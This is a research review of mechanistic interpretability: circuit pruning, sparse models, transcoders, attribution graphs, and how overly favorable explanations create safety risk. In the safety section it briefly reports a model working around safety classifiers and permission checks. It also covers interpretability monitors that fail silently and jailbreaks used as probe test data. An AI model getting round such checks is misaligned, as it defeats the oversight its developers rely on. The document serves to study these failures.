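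In Zhang's image classifier, freezing the sizes lowered the accuracy of circuits trained on labels by 22.6 points. Freezing them during mask training was unstable and left nine circuits with no nodes, so Zhang divides by the larger of the original and current sizes. This prevents the circuit from amplifying its signal. Zhang also trains each mask to reproduce the model's decisions instead of the correct labels, which removes the reward for correcting the model's mistakes.

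Circuits found in this way agreed with their models on about 90% of test images, while random circuits of the same size agreed on at most 68%. In an independent test, Zhang removed 70% of the original model's weights, then restored some of them for one class at a time. Restoring weights from the class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class, while restoring equal numbers from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. This is good evidence that the circuits contain what the model needs for each class, though it doesn't prove that they use it in the same way the model does.

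### How far the criticism reaches

Drori's criticism concerns the pruning method, not the training of sparse models. It may also apply less strongly to the circuits that Gao and colleagues published. Drori replaced deleted activations with zeros because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that using averages would have been more faithful and added about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. Gao and colleagues used averages, and they spent about a day on each of three circuits, intervening on nodes to check what they do. The bracket circuit also correctly predicted behavior on new inputs, a test that a false circuit should usually fail. Gao and colleagues didn't check the circuits for the other 17 tasks this closely.

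The claim that sparse models have smaller circuits is also less secure than it looks, because the measurement depends on pruning. Drori found smaller circuits in all the sparse models on two of three tasks, and in only some of them on the third, but used a similar pruning method. In Zhang's experiments, removing weights after training produced circuits with slightly more nodes than the original model's, by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points of all nodes. Without the limit on normalization, some of these circuits looked smaller. Zhang's models weren't trained to be sparse, so this doesn't refute Gao and colleagues' result, but someone should repeat that comparison with a method that blocks the shortcut.

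In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested sparse models without extracting circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when that weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". The rule counted as correct if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovered at least 75% of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a correct rule.

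| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On one new sample | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture, and the sparse one has about six times as many reliably explained weights. This is evidence for sparse training that the pruning problem doesn't affect. Still, by the strictest standard, most of the nonzero weights in both sparse models remain unexplained, and the figures in the first column, taken alone, make all four models look easier to understand than they are.

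Gao and colleagues also estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and they don't expect sparse models to match the leading models. To partly address this, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. The same procedure worked less well on a second task. Explaining a dense model this way takes two steps, from the dense model to the sparse one and then to a pruned circuit, and each step can introduce error.

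*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing models. It approximates a trained weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, ranks the units this produces by how much each pushes the output toward the right answer, and keeps the top ones. On models of up to 27 billion parameters, the resulting circuits need fewer connections than those from competing methods. Ranking leaves much less freedom in choosing a circuit than training a mask does, but keeping only helpful units still favors circuits that outperform the model, for the reason Hanna and colleagues gave.

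*Circuit Condensation* (2026) instead retrains the model until a behavior depends on fewer components. In 30 of 32 combinations of model and task, the resulting circuits were smaller than those that Hanna and colleagues' method found in the original model, by a factor of about eight on average. When the weights stayed fixed, the same search found larger circuits than their method in 29 of the 32, so the improvement comes from changing the model. The smaller circuit therefore describes the retrained model, and whether it also describes the original needs a separate test.

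## Sparse dictionaries that replace parts of a model

Researchers can also leave a model's weights unchanged and train a second network to replace some of its layers. This network has far more units than the layers it replaces, but only a few are active at once, and many seem to respond to something a person can name. Hanna and Mueller built their garden-path circuits from units like these, and one of the circuits scored 3.48.

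### From activations to computation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector *x* from one place in the model and rewrites it as a weighted sum of dictionary entries, usually called features:

*f* = ReLU(*W*(in) *x* + *b*)

*x̂* = *W*(out) *f* + *b′*

Each number in *f* is the activity of one feature, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. The dictionary is usually larger than the number of dimensions in *x*, because networks appear to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give the usual training loss:

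loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ · (sum of the feature activities)

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the second puts a price λ on activity, so most features stay at zero.

The sparsity penalty also determines what the reconstruction leaves out. For example, suppose *x* = 3*d*₁ + 0.2*d*₂, where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are perpendicular features of length 1, and λ is 0.5. Including the second feature would reduce the squared error by 0.04 but increase the penalty by 0.10, so the best solution drops it. As with SVD, the dropped part may be noise or a signal the model depends on.

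A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so the first term of its loss becomes ‖MLP(*x*) − *x̂*‖². *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes the difference: SAEs reconstruct activations, whereas transcoders "imitate sublayers' input-output behavior". This makes it much easier to trace how one feature affects another, because the trace can go through the transcoder instead of the nonlinear step inside the MLP.

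Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, thinks researchers, himself included, underestimated how big a change it was to move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE only describes what the activations contain and leaves the computing to the model's own layers, whereas a transcoder does the computing itself. Even with clear features and a small error on its training data, a transcoder can reach its outputs by different steps than the model does, and it may then behave differently on other data. Olah adds that these differences are limited because each transcoder replaces only one layer and has to predict that layer's actual output. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to match in memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm.

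### The model behind attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to replace all the MLPs in a language model at Anthropic. Their version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

*ŷ*(layer *n*) = Σ *W*(*m*→*n*) *f*(layer *m*), summed over all layers *m* up to *n*

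They trained such transcoders on an 18-layer research model, with up to 10 million features, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million. Their "replacement model" substitutes the transcoders' reconstructions for the MLPs and keeps the attention layers.

For the 18-layer model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to filter out trivial ones. The original is therefore 100% accurate on this set, and the accuracy gap is −50 points. The set can't show whether the replacement corrects the original's mistakes, because it includes none. The same limit applies to Friedman and colleagues' main agreement figures for code.

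Agreement can be much higher on other prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model had the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time on the study's own prompts. Their accuracies on those prompts can therefore differ by at most 1.3 percentage points.

To explain a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for that one prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and the sizes used in normalization at the values the original model produced, and they add an error term at each layer. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* writes the decomposition as

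activation = Σ (feature activity × feature direction) + error.

The error is whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, so adding it back makes the local model match the original exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the match on a fixed prompt would be exact even if the dictionary were useless, because the error terms would then hold everything.

An attribution graph shows how the input tokens, features and error terms of the local model contribute to its output. The error terms have no incoming arrows because nothing in the graph explains them. Ameisen and colleagues use a replacement score, which is roughly the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to input tokens through features. In one of their examples, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. When a request to write malware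 was disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show where Claude's refusal came from.

Because the outputs are guaranteed to match, the useful evidence comes from interventions. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model, the effects on other features correlated at 0.72 with the influences in the graph. When they disturbed the local replacement and the original in the same way, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew quickly over further layers.

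*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a successful intervention by the same group. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activates a feature for Texas and answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld object that a graph explains the substitute model first, and explains the original only if the substitute is faithful to it. They accept that the intervention reduces this problem, because the new answer comes from the original model, but the changed features still belong to the transcoder.

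### A memorized point that the target lacks

Olah's toy model shows a transcoder inventing a mechanism. The original is a one-layer network that computes the absolute value of every input, which takes two ReLU units per coordinate:

*y*ᵢ = |*x*ᵢ| = ReLU(*x*ᵢ) + ReLU(−*x*ᵢ)

Most coordinates of a training input are zero, and the others are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the two units per coordinate.

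Olah then made one input appear repeatedly:

*p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

With *p* making up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature,

*y* += *p* · ReLU(*g*(*p* · *x*) − *b*),

where *g* and *b* are positive numbers. To see what it does, take *g* = 1 and *b* = 2. On *p* itself, *p* · *x* is 3, so the feature has activity 1 and outputs *p*, which is correct. On an input with only one of the three coordinates active, *p* · *x* is at most 1 and the feature stays silent. The general solution needs three active features to handle *p*, while the memorized one needs only itself. The transcoder's ordinary features for the three coordinates also shifted so that they no longer responded to *p*.

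The original network treats *p* like any other input, so someone who trusted the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network had memorized it. Olah found that the transcoder memorizes *p* only if the data contains a repeated point and the loss rewards sparsity, and that the effect depends on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

The memorized feature also gives wrong answers near *p*. If the third coordinate falls to 0.5, *p* · *x* is 2.5 and the feature outputs 0.5 in all three coordinates. If the other features are still inactive, the transcoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) where the network returns (1, 1, 0.5).

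Olah's remedy uses the Jacobian, the table of slopes that shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the absolute value at *p*, the slopes for the first three coordinates are 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, because each input affects only its own output. For the memorized feature in the example, all nine slopes are 1. Olah therefore added a penalty for the difference between the two tables:

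‖*J*(MLP) − *J*(transcoder)‖²

Computing full Jacobians would take a lot of computation, so he instead multiplies both by a random vector *v* and penalizes ‖*J*(MLP)*v* − *J*(transcoder)*v*‖². Averaged over many random vectors, this equals the penalty on the full Jacobians up to a constant factor. The penalty removed the memorized feature, but the features for the three coordinates remained slightly inaccurate.

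A transcoder can get around this penalty by learning features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty, but their steep slopes make the Jacobian look right. Olah reports that a sparsity penalty that counts active features more directly helps considerably. In real models, a perfect match may not be desirable. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things, activating it should produce one large component in the Jacobian and nine small ones, and a transcoder shouldn't have to reproduce the small ones. Olah presents this work as preliminary, and he tested the remedy only on this toy problem.

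### A lookup table in place of two steps

Cross-layer transcoders can get the mechanism wrong in another way, which Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read if the later features only repeat the first one. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other, an interaction that the cross-layer graph leaves out.

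*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this on a network whose mechanism is known because the researchers set its weights by hand. It computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer compares the inputs in each pair:

*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), *f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)

*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1), *h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

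If *a* and *b* differ, one of *e* and *f* is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same holds for *g* and *h*. The second layer combines the results:

*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1)

This is 1 only if both pairs differ, which is the case for four of the 16 possible inputs:

| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | Active units in the first layer | *i* |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | *e* and *g* | 1 |
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | *e* and *h* | 1 |
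| −1, 1, 1, −1 | *f* and *g* | 1 |
| −1, 1, −1, 1 | *f* and *h* | 1 |

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly but used no features in the second layer. It used eight features in the first layer instead. Four of them each detected one row of the table and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer, and the other four detected pairs that don't differ. The transcoder had turned a two-step computation into a lookup table. Separate transcoders for each layer also reproduced the outputs perfectly, and the one for the second layer correctly read its input from *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*.

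The sparsity penalty favors the lookup table because it grows with the number of active features but increases little when an active feature writes to more layers. In Anthropic's training method, the penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of *N* layers, the combined length is √*N*. One feature writing to nine layers has a combined length of 3, while nine separate features writing to one layer each have a total of 9. A transcoder can therefore reduce the penalty by moving work into early features, even if the original model does that work later.

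In both toy cases, the transcoder makes the model look worse than it is, and specifically more like a memorizer. Olah's transcoder represents the model's general rule as having a memorized exception, and the cross-layer transcoder represents a reusable two-step procedure as a list of cases.

The evidence from real language models is less direct, since nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders trained in a comparable way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the cross-layer graphs attributed nearly all of the output to features in the first two layers, while attributions from separate transcoders accumulated steadily with depth. Both results fit the theory, but a cross-layer transcoder that correctly merged repeated features would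 also shift activity toward early layers.

The most concrete comparison uses the MIT license, a standard text Gemma has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the next word is "sell". The separate transcoders had features for words about selling and others that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Weakening them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a license the researchers had made up. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph suggested that Gemma simply looks up the memorized text.

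The interventions are good evidence that Gemma uses general information about verbs here. They don't establish that the architecture caused the difference, because different groups trained the two sets of transcoders. The researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer account could be right and that the intermediate steps could be an artifact of the separate transcoders.

They suggested penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to, or limiting how many layers it can write to, but had not tested either. One commenter tried separate penalties on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how activity was distributed across layers.

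### Does the mechanism matter if the outputs agree?

When the researchers first posted this work online, readers disagreed about whether the lookup table was a real failure. One commenter cared about an unfaithful circuit only if it led to wrong predictions on out-of-distribution inputs, and asked for inputs other than 1 and −1 on which the transcoder and the network differ. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, liked the proposed test but considers faithfulness a stronger requirement than matching outputs, because two models could multiply any numbers perfectly by different methods, just as Quicksort and Mergesort produce the same sorted list in different ways.

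The commenter's test is easy to try with a simplified lookup table that adds up the outputs of four units such as ReLU(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* − 3), one for each row of the table above. This lookup table matches the hand-built network on all 16 inputs, but the two disagree when *a* = 1.5, *b* = −1.5 and *c* = *d* = 1. In the network, *e* is 2, so *i* is 1, which wrongly indicates that both pairs differ even though *c* and *d* are equal. All four units of the lookup table give 0, which is correct. A substitute that makes the network look like a memorizer can therefore still overstate the network's accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

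Lange's stricter requirement matters to anyone who wants to change the model. Setting *e* to zero between the two layers changes the network's answer for two of the four rows, but it doesn't change the final answer of a transcoder that computes *i* directly from *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. For predicting answers to unmodified inputs, it is enough that the transcoder and the network agree on all of them, as it was for the permutation networks.

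### Unfamiliar inputs

Dictionaries often work less well on data unlike their training data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs can handle new combinations of known concepts. The researchers used artificial activations so that they would know the correct dictionary. Each activation combined a few concepts from a set that had more concepts than the activation had dimensions. They withheld certain combinations during training. For example, concept 1 might appear with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3.

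A classifier that used the SAE's features then had to detect whether concept 1 was strongly active. If concept 1 always occurs with concept 2 in training, a feature that mixes the two works well until the new combination appears. SAE features gave no consistent advantage over the raw activations on these tests. The activations did contain the necessary information, since a method that used the correct dictionary and solved for the active concepts separately on each input reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000.

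To locate the problem, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the SAE's dictionary and replaced only its encoder with the slower method. This barely helped, because many of the dictionary's directions were wrong. Learning a new dictionary with the slower method worked better for up to 500 concepts, with 92% accuracy on new combinations compared with 83% for a linear probe. However, it also failed at larger sizes. More training data improved the slower method but not the SAEs.

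Classifiers built on the slower method averaged 95.8% on eight text classification tasks using activations from Gemma 2 2B, compared with 94.6% for an SAE and 95.6% for raw activations. These tasks contain no withheld combinations, so they show only that the method is practical for a real model. In the artificial tests, the SAEs made the activations look less informative than they were.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, argue that such failures occur because, on new kinds of text, a model's activations vary along different directions from those the dictionary learned. They measure the mismatch between the two sets of main directions and prove that it controls how much of the activations is lost when they are projected onto the dictionary's directions. Their repair rotates the dictionary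 toward the new directions and then refits it, leaving the encoder unchanged. It needs about 2,000 unlabeled activation vectors and took half a second for GPT-2 small. The table shows how much the language model's loss changed when a transcoder's reconstruction replaced the real activations.

| New text | Original transcoder | Retrained from scratch | Realigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text newer than the model | 0.0281 | 0.0218 | 0.0167 |
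| Financial filings | 0.0201 | 0.0015 | 0.0009 |
| Prompts designed to elicit false answers | 0.0473 | 0.2763 | 0.0014 |

The improvement was much smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, where realigning an SAE reduced the change in loss on the third kind of text from 0.0652 to 0.0602. Better geometry also doesn't guarantee a better explanation. In GPT-2, the rotation alone completely removed the measured mismatch, but switching off the top features then affected the output less than before (0.44 instead of 0.74 on the paper's scale). This score improved on the original only after the refitting step.

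The loss figures are absolute values, so they don't show whether a reconstruction made GPT-2 better or worse at predicting text. Realigning changes what each feature writes but not when it is active, so a label based on the inputs that activate a feature will stay the same even if the feature's effect has changed.

### Substitutes that improve the model

The clearest measured improvements come from image models. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, replaced MLPs in CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text labels. CLIP divides an image into patches and has an additional position that summarizes the whole image. One version of CLIP got 61.65% right on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. With one type of transcoder at all positions, accuracy changed as follows:

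| MLPs replaced | Accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 layers | 61.11% | −0.5 points |
| Last 5 layers | 62.85% | +1.2 points |
| Last 9 layers | 55.69% | −6.0 points |
| All 12 layers | 48.41% | −13.2 points |

Replacing the last five MLPs only at the image patches gave the best result, 63.18%, which is 1.5 points above the original. Chance and selection may account for some of this gain, since only 7 of the 36 variants tested on this model and dataset beat the original. But the same type of transcoder improved a second version of CLIP from 65.97% to 67.24% when it replaced the same layers. CLIP is a general-purpose model, but the researchers trained these transcoders on CIFAR-100, so the transcoders may have removed variation that is irrelevant to that dataset. On the other two datasets, the gains were at most about half a point.

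Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) had seen a related effect in *Prisma*, where replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions lowered the model's loss at some layers of CLIP and DINO, another image model. They suggest that the SAEs remove noise, but they don't settle the mechanism. They saw no significant improvement with transcoders for CLIP. A lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers, as with the modular addition networks.

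None of the language-model studies above reports that substituting a reconstruction raised accuracy on a task. Ameisen and colleagues' 50% figure couldn't have shown such an improvement, and Lim and colleagues' absolute values don't distinguish improvements from declines. So far, the measured gains from complete substitutes are small and limited to image classification.

### Missing error terms and tidy labels

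An interpretation based on a dictionary can predict better behavior than the model has, even when the replacement performs worse than the model, because people rarely describe everything in a graph. Suppose a model gets a question wrong. The features in the graph favor the right answer by 2, but the error terms favor a wrong one by 3. The full graph reproduces the mistake, but someone who describes only the readable features would predict the right answer.

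Pruning leaves more out. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, a mild setting kept 236 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.87, while the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a score of 0.70. Completeness measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for. Ameisen and colleagues call their published accounts simplified stories of an already limited understanding. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that in earlier work with SAE features, the circuits that researchers actually interpreted had a faithfulness score of only 0.21.

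Freezing attention can hide a step at which the model might fail. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. Anyone who extends this explanation to a longer text with several aunts has to assume that the model will again attend to the right name.

Feature labels tend to sound more general than the features are. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, although many features looked as if they meant "say *during*". In Claude's addition circuit, they mistakenly thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They expect such mistakes to be worse for less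 clear-cut concepts, such as different kinds of refusal.

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. As Šekrst and Geld point out, testing whether the label predicts the feature's activity can't distinguish what the feature does from something that occurs alongside it, so a label that scores well may fail when the data changes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues explain that a feature found by searching for tigers may be active on every picture of a tiger and also on every picture of a car, so "tiger" may not describe it. Even a feature that perfectly separates tigers from everything else in a dataset may respond to many things the dataset doesn't contain.

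## The safety risk of an explanation that is too favorable

Little depends on whether a feature labeled "tiger" really represents tigers. A label such as "recognizes harmful requests" matters more, because a company may rely on it when deciding whether to release a model. An explanation that is too favorable could then cause harm in four steps:

1. Researchers check the explanation on ordinary inputs, and it fits.
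2. The explanation names a mechanism that sounds general.
3. The people responsible for the model treat the mechanism as evidence that it will behave safely.
4. After release, the model receives inputs on which the mechanism doesn't work as described.

Suppose an assistant makes payments for a bank's customers. In test conversations, researchers find that certain features are active whenever the customer hasn't approved a payment, and that the assistant then refuses to pay. They wrongly conclude that it checks for the customer's approval. The features are actually active whenever words like "approved" are missing from the recent text. The tests didn't reveal this because only the customer used such words in them. After release, customers forward emails in which a supplier writes "approved", and the assistant sometimes pays without the customer's approval.

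*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar ambiguity in a translation model that has to choose a masculine or feminine Spanish word for "doctor". In the paper's toy data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors, so a neuron that is active for male doctors could represent either profession or gender. If it represents profession, the model is relying on a stereotype, but if it represents gender, the neuron is no evidence of bias. The data doesn't favor either interpretation, and an auditor who chooses the gender interpretation will clear the model.

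### Rare failures and clean tests

Behavioral tests often can't catch such mistakes if the failures are rare. Suppose the explanation of the payment assistant implies that one in 100,000 requests leads to a wrong payment. But 1% of requests include a forwarded email, and the assistant makes a wrong payment on a tenth of those, so the true rate is one in 1,000.

| | If the explanation is right | At the true rate |
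|---|---|---|
| Failures per request | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected failures in 10 million requests | 100 | 10,000 |
| Expected failures in 1,000 tests | 0.01 | 1 |
| Chance that 1,000 tests find no failure | 99% | 37% |

The last row is the chance of a clean run of 1,000 tests, (1 − failure rate)^1,000. If the explanation is right, this chance is only 2.7 times as high as it is at the true failure rate. Reducing the chance of a misleading clean run to 5% would take about 3,000 tests.

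Suppose the bank was 90% confident in the explanation before testing and thought the only alternative was a failure rate of one in 1,000. After a clean run, it should be 96% confident. The remaining 4% matters because the alternative rate would mean 10,000 failures. The bank should therefore expect about 500 failures (0.96 × 100 + 0.04 × 10,000), roughly five times as many as the explanation implies.

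These calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of later requests. If no test contains a forwarded email, the assistant could pass a million of them and still fail at the true rate after release.

Developers do see failures this rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks while Anthropic staff were using it. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. If a failure occurs in exactly 0.01% of responses, 1,000 random tests would miss it about 90% of the time.

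### Why the two errors have different costs

Suppose releasing an unsafe model causes a loss of 100 units, delaying a safe one causes a loss of 1, and the other two outcomes cause no loss. If *p* is the probability that the model is unsafe, the expected loss is 100*p* from release and 1 − *p* from delay. Release is the better choice only if *p* is below 1/101, or about 1%.

Now suppose *p* is 5%, but the company believes it is 0.5% because of a favorable explanation. The company releases the model at an expected loss of 5, when a delay would have had an expected loss of 0.95. In the opposite case, *p* is 0.5% and the company believes it is 5%. It delays at an expected loss of 0.995, when release would have had an expected loss of 0.5. Both estimates are wrong by a factor of ten, but the favorable error adds 4.05 to the expected loss, about eight times the 0.495 that the unfavorable error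 adds.

This result depends on how much harm we assume each kind of mistake does. Barez and colleagues point out that delay also does harm, because it postpones a model's benefits and the feedback from real use. For a product that can do little damage, an overly pessimistic explanation could be the worse mistake.

Favorable errors are also harder to discover. Further tests may show that a company is wrong about its model, but the company has less reason to run them if it thinks the model is safe. Barez and colleagues warn that tools based on a model's internals can fail silently, since a monitor that misses a dangerous activation doesn't report an error.

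For harmful abilities, such as planning a cyberattack, the danger is instead an explanation that makes a model look less capable than it is. Several simplifications err in this direction. Dropping minor directions from attention heads made the bracket-matching networks look worse on new structures, and cross-layer transcoders can make a general procedure look like memorized cases. An auditor who found only memorized cases might wrongly conclude that a model could repeat known attacks but not devise new ones.

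### Olah's concern about narrow distributions

In a 2023 online discussion, Chris Olah of Anthropic said his main goal was to know whether models will be safe on inputs unlike those researchers have studied. He was therefore much more worried about explanations that hold only on a narrow range of inputs than about general but incomplete ones.

He compares the two kinds of explanation to two descriptions of proteins that compete to bind to the same site. One is a table of how strongly each protein binds. The other is a list of which proteins block which others in practice. The list is shorter and easier to use, but it may be wrong under unusual conditions. A biologist can use the table to work out what will happen even then. Suppose protein A binds ten times as strongly as protein B, and the two are usually equally common. The list would show that A blocks B. But if B becomes 100 times as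 common as A, B will occupy most of the sites, which a biologist could predict from the table but not from the list.

Olah's concern comes partly from experience. In Anthropic's early days, he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He quickly found patterns and began to form partial explanations. When he went back to the full training data, "the story fell apart". The components he thought he understood also did other things, which were often their main functions. He calls this a very casual investigation, so it is weak evidence about how often such explanations fail, but it shows that they can mislead an experienced researcher.

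He distinguishes this from a milder mistake, such as taking a neuron for a detector of golden retrievers when it detects floppy ears. The theory is wrong, but the neuron still does only one thing. It is worse if a neuron seems to detect numbers divisible by seven but mostly does something unrelated on other text, because the unrelated activity can interfere with whatever the researcher thinks the neuron is for. The misreading of the payment assistant's features is an example of the milder mistake, which suggests that it can do just as much harm in practice.

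Olah was particularly concerned about work that used causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's method for testing explanations, on narrow sets of inputs. A Redwood researcher mostly agreed, and doubted that studying a real model on a narrow task, such as identifying indirect objects, teaches much more than training a toy model on that task. The researcher had skimmed between 10,000 and 100,000 passages of web text and thought this exact task was far from central to what language models do. Olah replied that he might even prefer the toy model, because it is clearer what is true of it and that the findings may not carry over.

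The Redwood researcher also defended some narrow studies. If a model behaves strangely on one kind of input, someone has to study that kind of input, although the cause of the strange behavior will probably involve how the model behaves on other inputs.

The post that started the discussion argues that researchers can't understand a model without considering its data. It describes a hypothetical attention head that suggests related nouns in news articles. In Python files, the same head attends strongly to Python keywords and contributes nothing. Someone who read only the weights for individual pairs of words would expect the head to suggest nouns in Python files too. Ignoring the data can also produce an explanation that is too general.

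Olah agrees that researchers should use data, and he would accept an explanation based on the whole training distribution if there were a strong theoretical reason to expect it to generalize. The disagreement is mainly about how far to trust an explanation based on a narrow set of inputs, and the only way to settle that for a particular explanation is to test it on other inputs.

### Features for refusal and harmful intent

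Studies of safety-relevant features have found that the choice of training data matters a great deal. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, examined refusals in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Arditi and colleagues had already linked refusals to a particular direction in a model's activations, so Kissane and colleagues knew what a good dictionary of features should contain. They trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer, one using web text and the other using conversations with chatbots. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens.

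The web-text and chat dictionaries scored similarly on the usual measures. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations on chat data with reconstructions, the web-text dictionary preserved 95.1% of the model's predictive performance and the chat dictionary preserved 96.2%, where 0% is the performance with the activations set to zero. But it took more than 32 features from the web-text dictionary to represent the refusal direction better than a single feature from the chat dictionary did.

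The features also differed in meaning. The top three in the chat dictionary were active at the end of harmful or harmless requests. One of the top three in the web-text dictionary was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Kissane and colleagues suggest that web pages often mention harmful things but rarely contain harmful instructions, so a dictionary of limited size won't include a feature for such instructions.

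*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, an earlier study by the same group, found that dictionaries work surprisingly well when moved between a language model and its chat version. The two results are compatible because the earlier study averaged its measures over web text, which can hide the loss of one important feature. The refusal study is preliminary and used one small model, with one dictionary per dataset.

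Even the refusal direction may be less meaningful than its name suggests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several refusal directions that point different ways in the model's activations. Strengthening any of them makes the model refuse more often, even when the request is harmless. They differ mostly in how the model refuses, for instance by citing a policy or by asking for missing context. Describing one of them as the model's judgment that a request is harmful would be too favorable to the model.

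Detecting harmful requests is a more practical test. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B to recognize when a user wants something harmful, whether or not the model refuses. The 4,046 training examples included four jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and harmless tasks that look harmful, such as counting the words in a dangerous request. The out-of-distribution set contained 3,850 examples from other sources, with two new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks.

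| Input to the probe | Training data | New examples of the same kind | New sources and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sparse autoencoder feature | Poor fit | | |
| About 20 features | Good fit | Works well | Distinctly worse |
| All activations | Good fit | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |

The sparse probes generalized worse than the ordinary probes, although Smith and colleagues had expected them to generalize better because a probe with only a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to pick up coincidences. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe that used the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the real activations also did worse on the new sources, which suggests the dictionary discards relevant information. The comparison slightly favors the ordinary probes, because the researchers used the sparse features to find and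 remove accidental formatting differences that the ordinary probes might otherwise have relied on.

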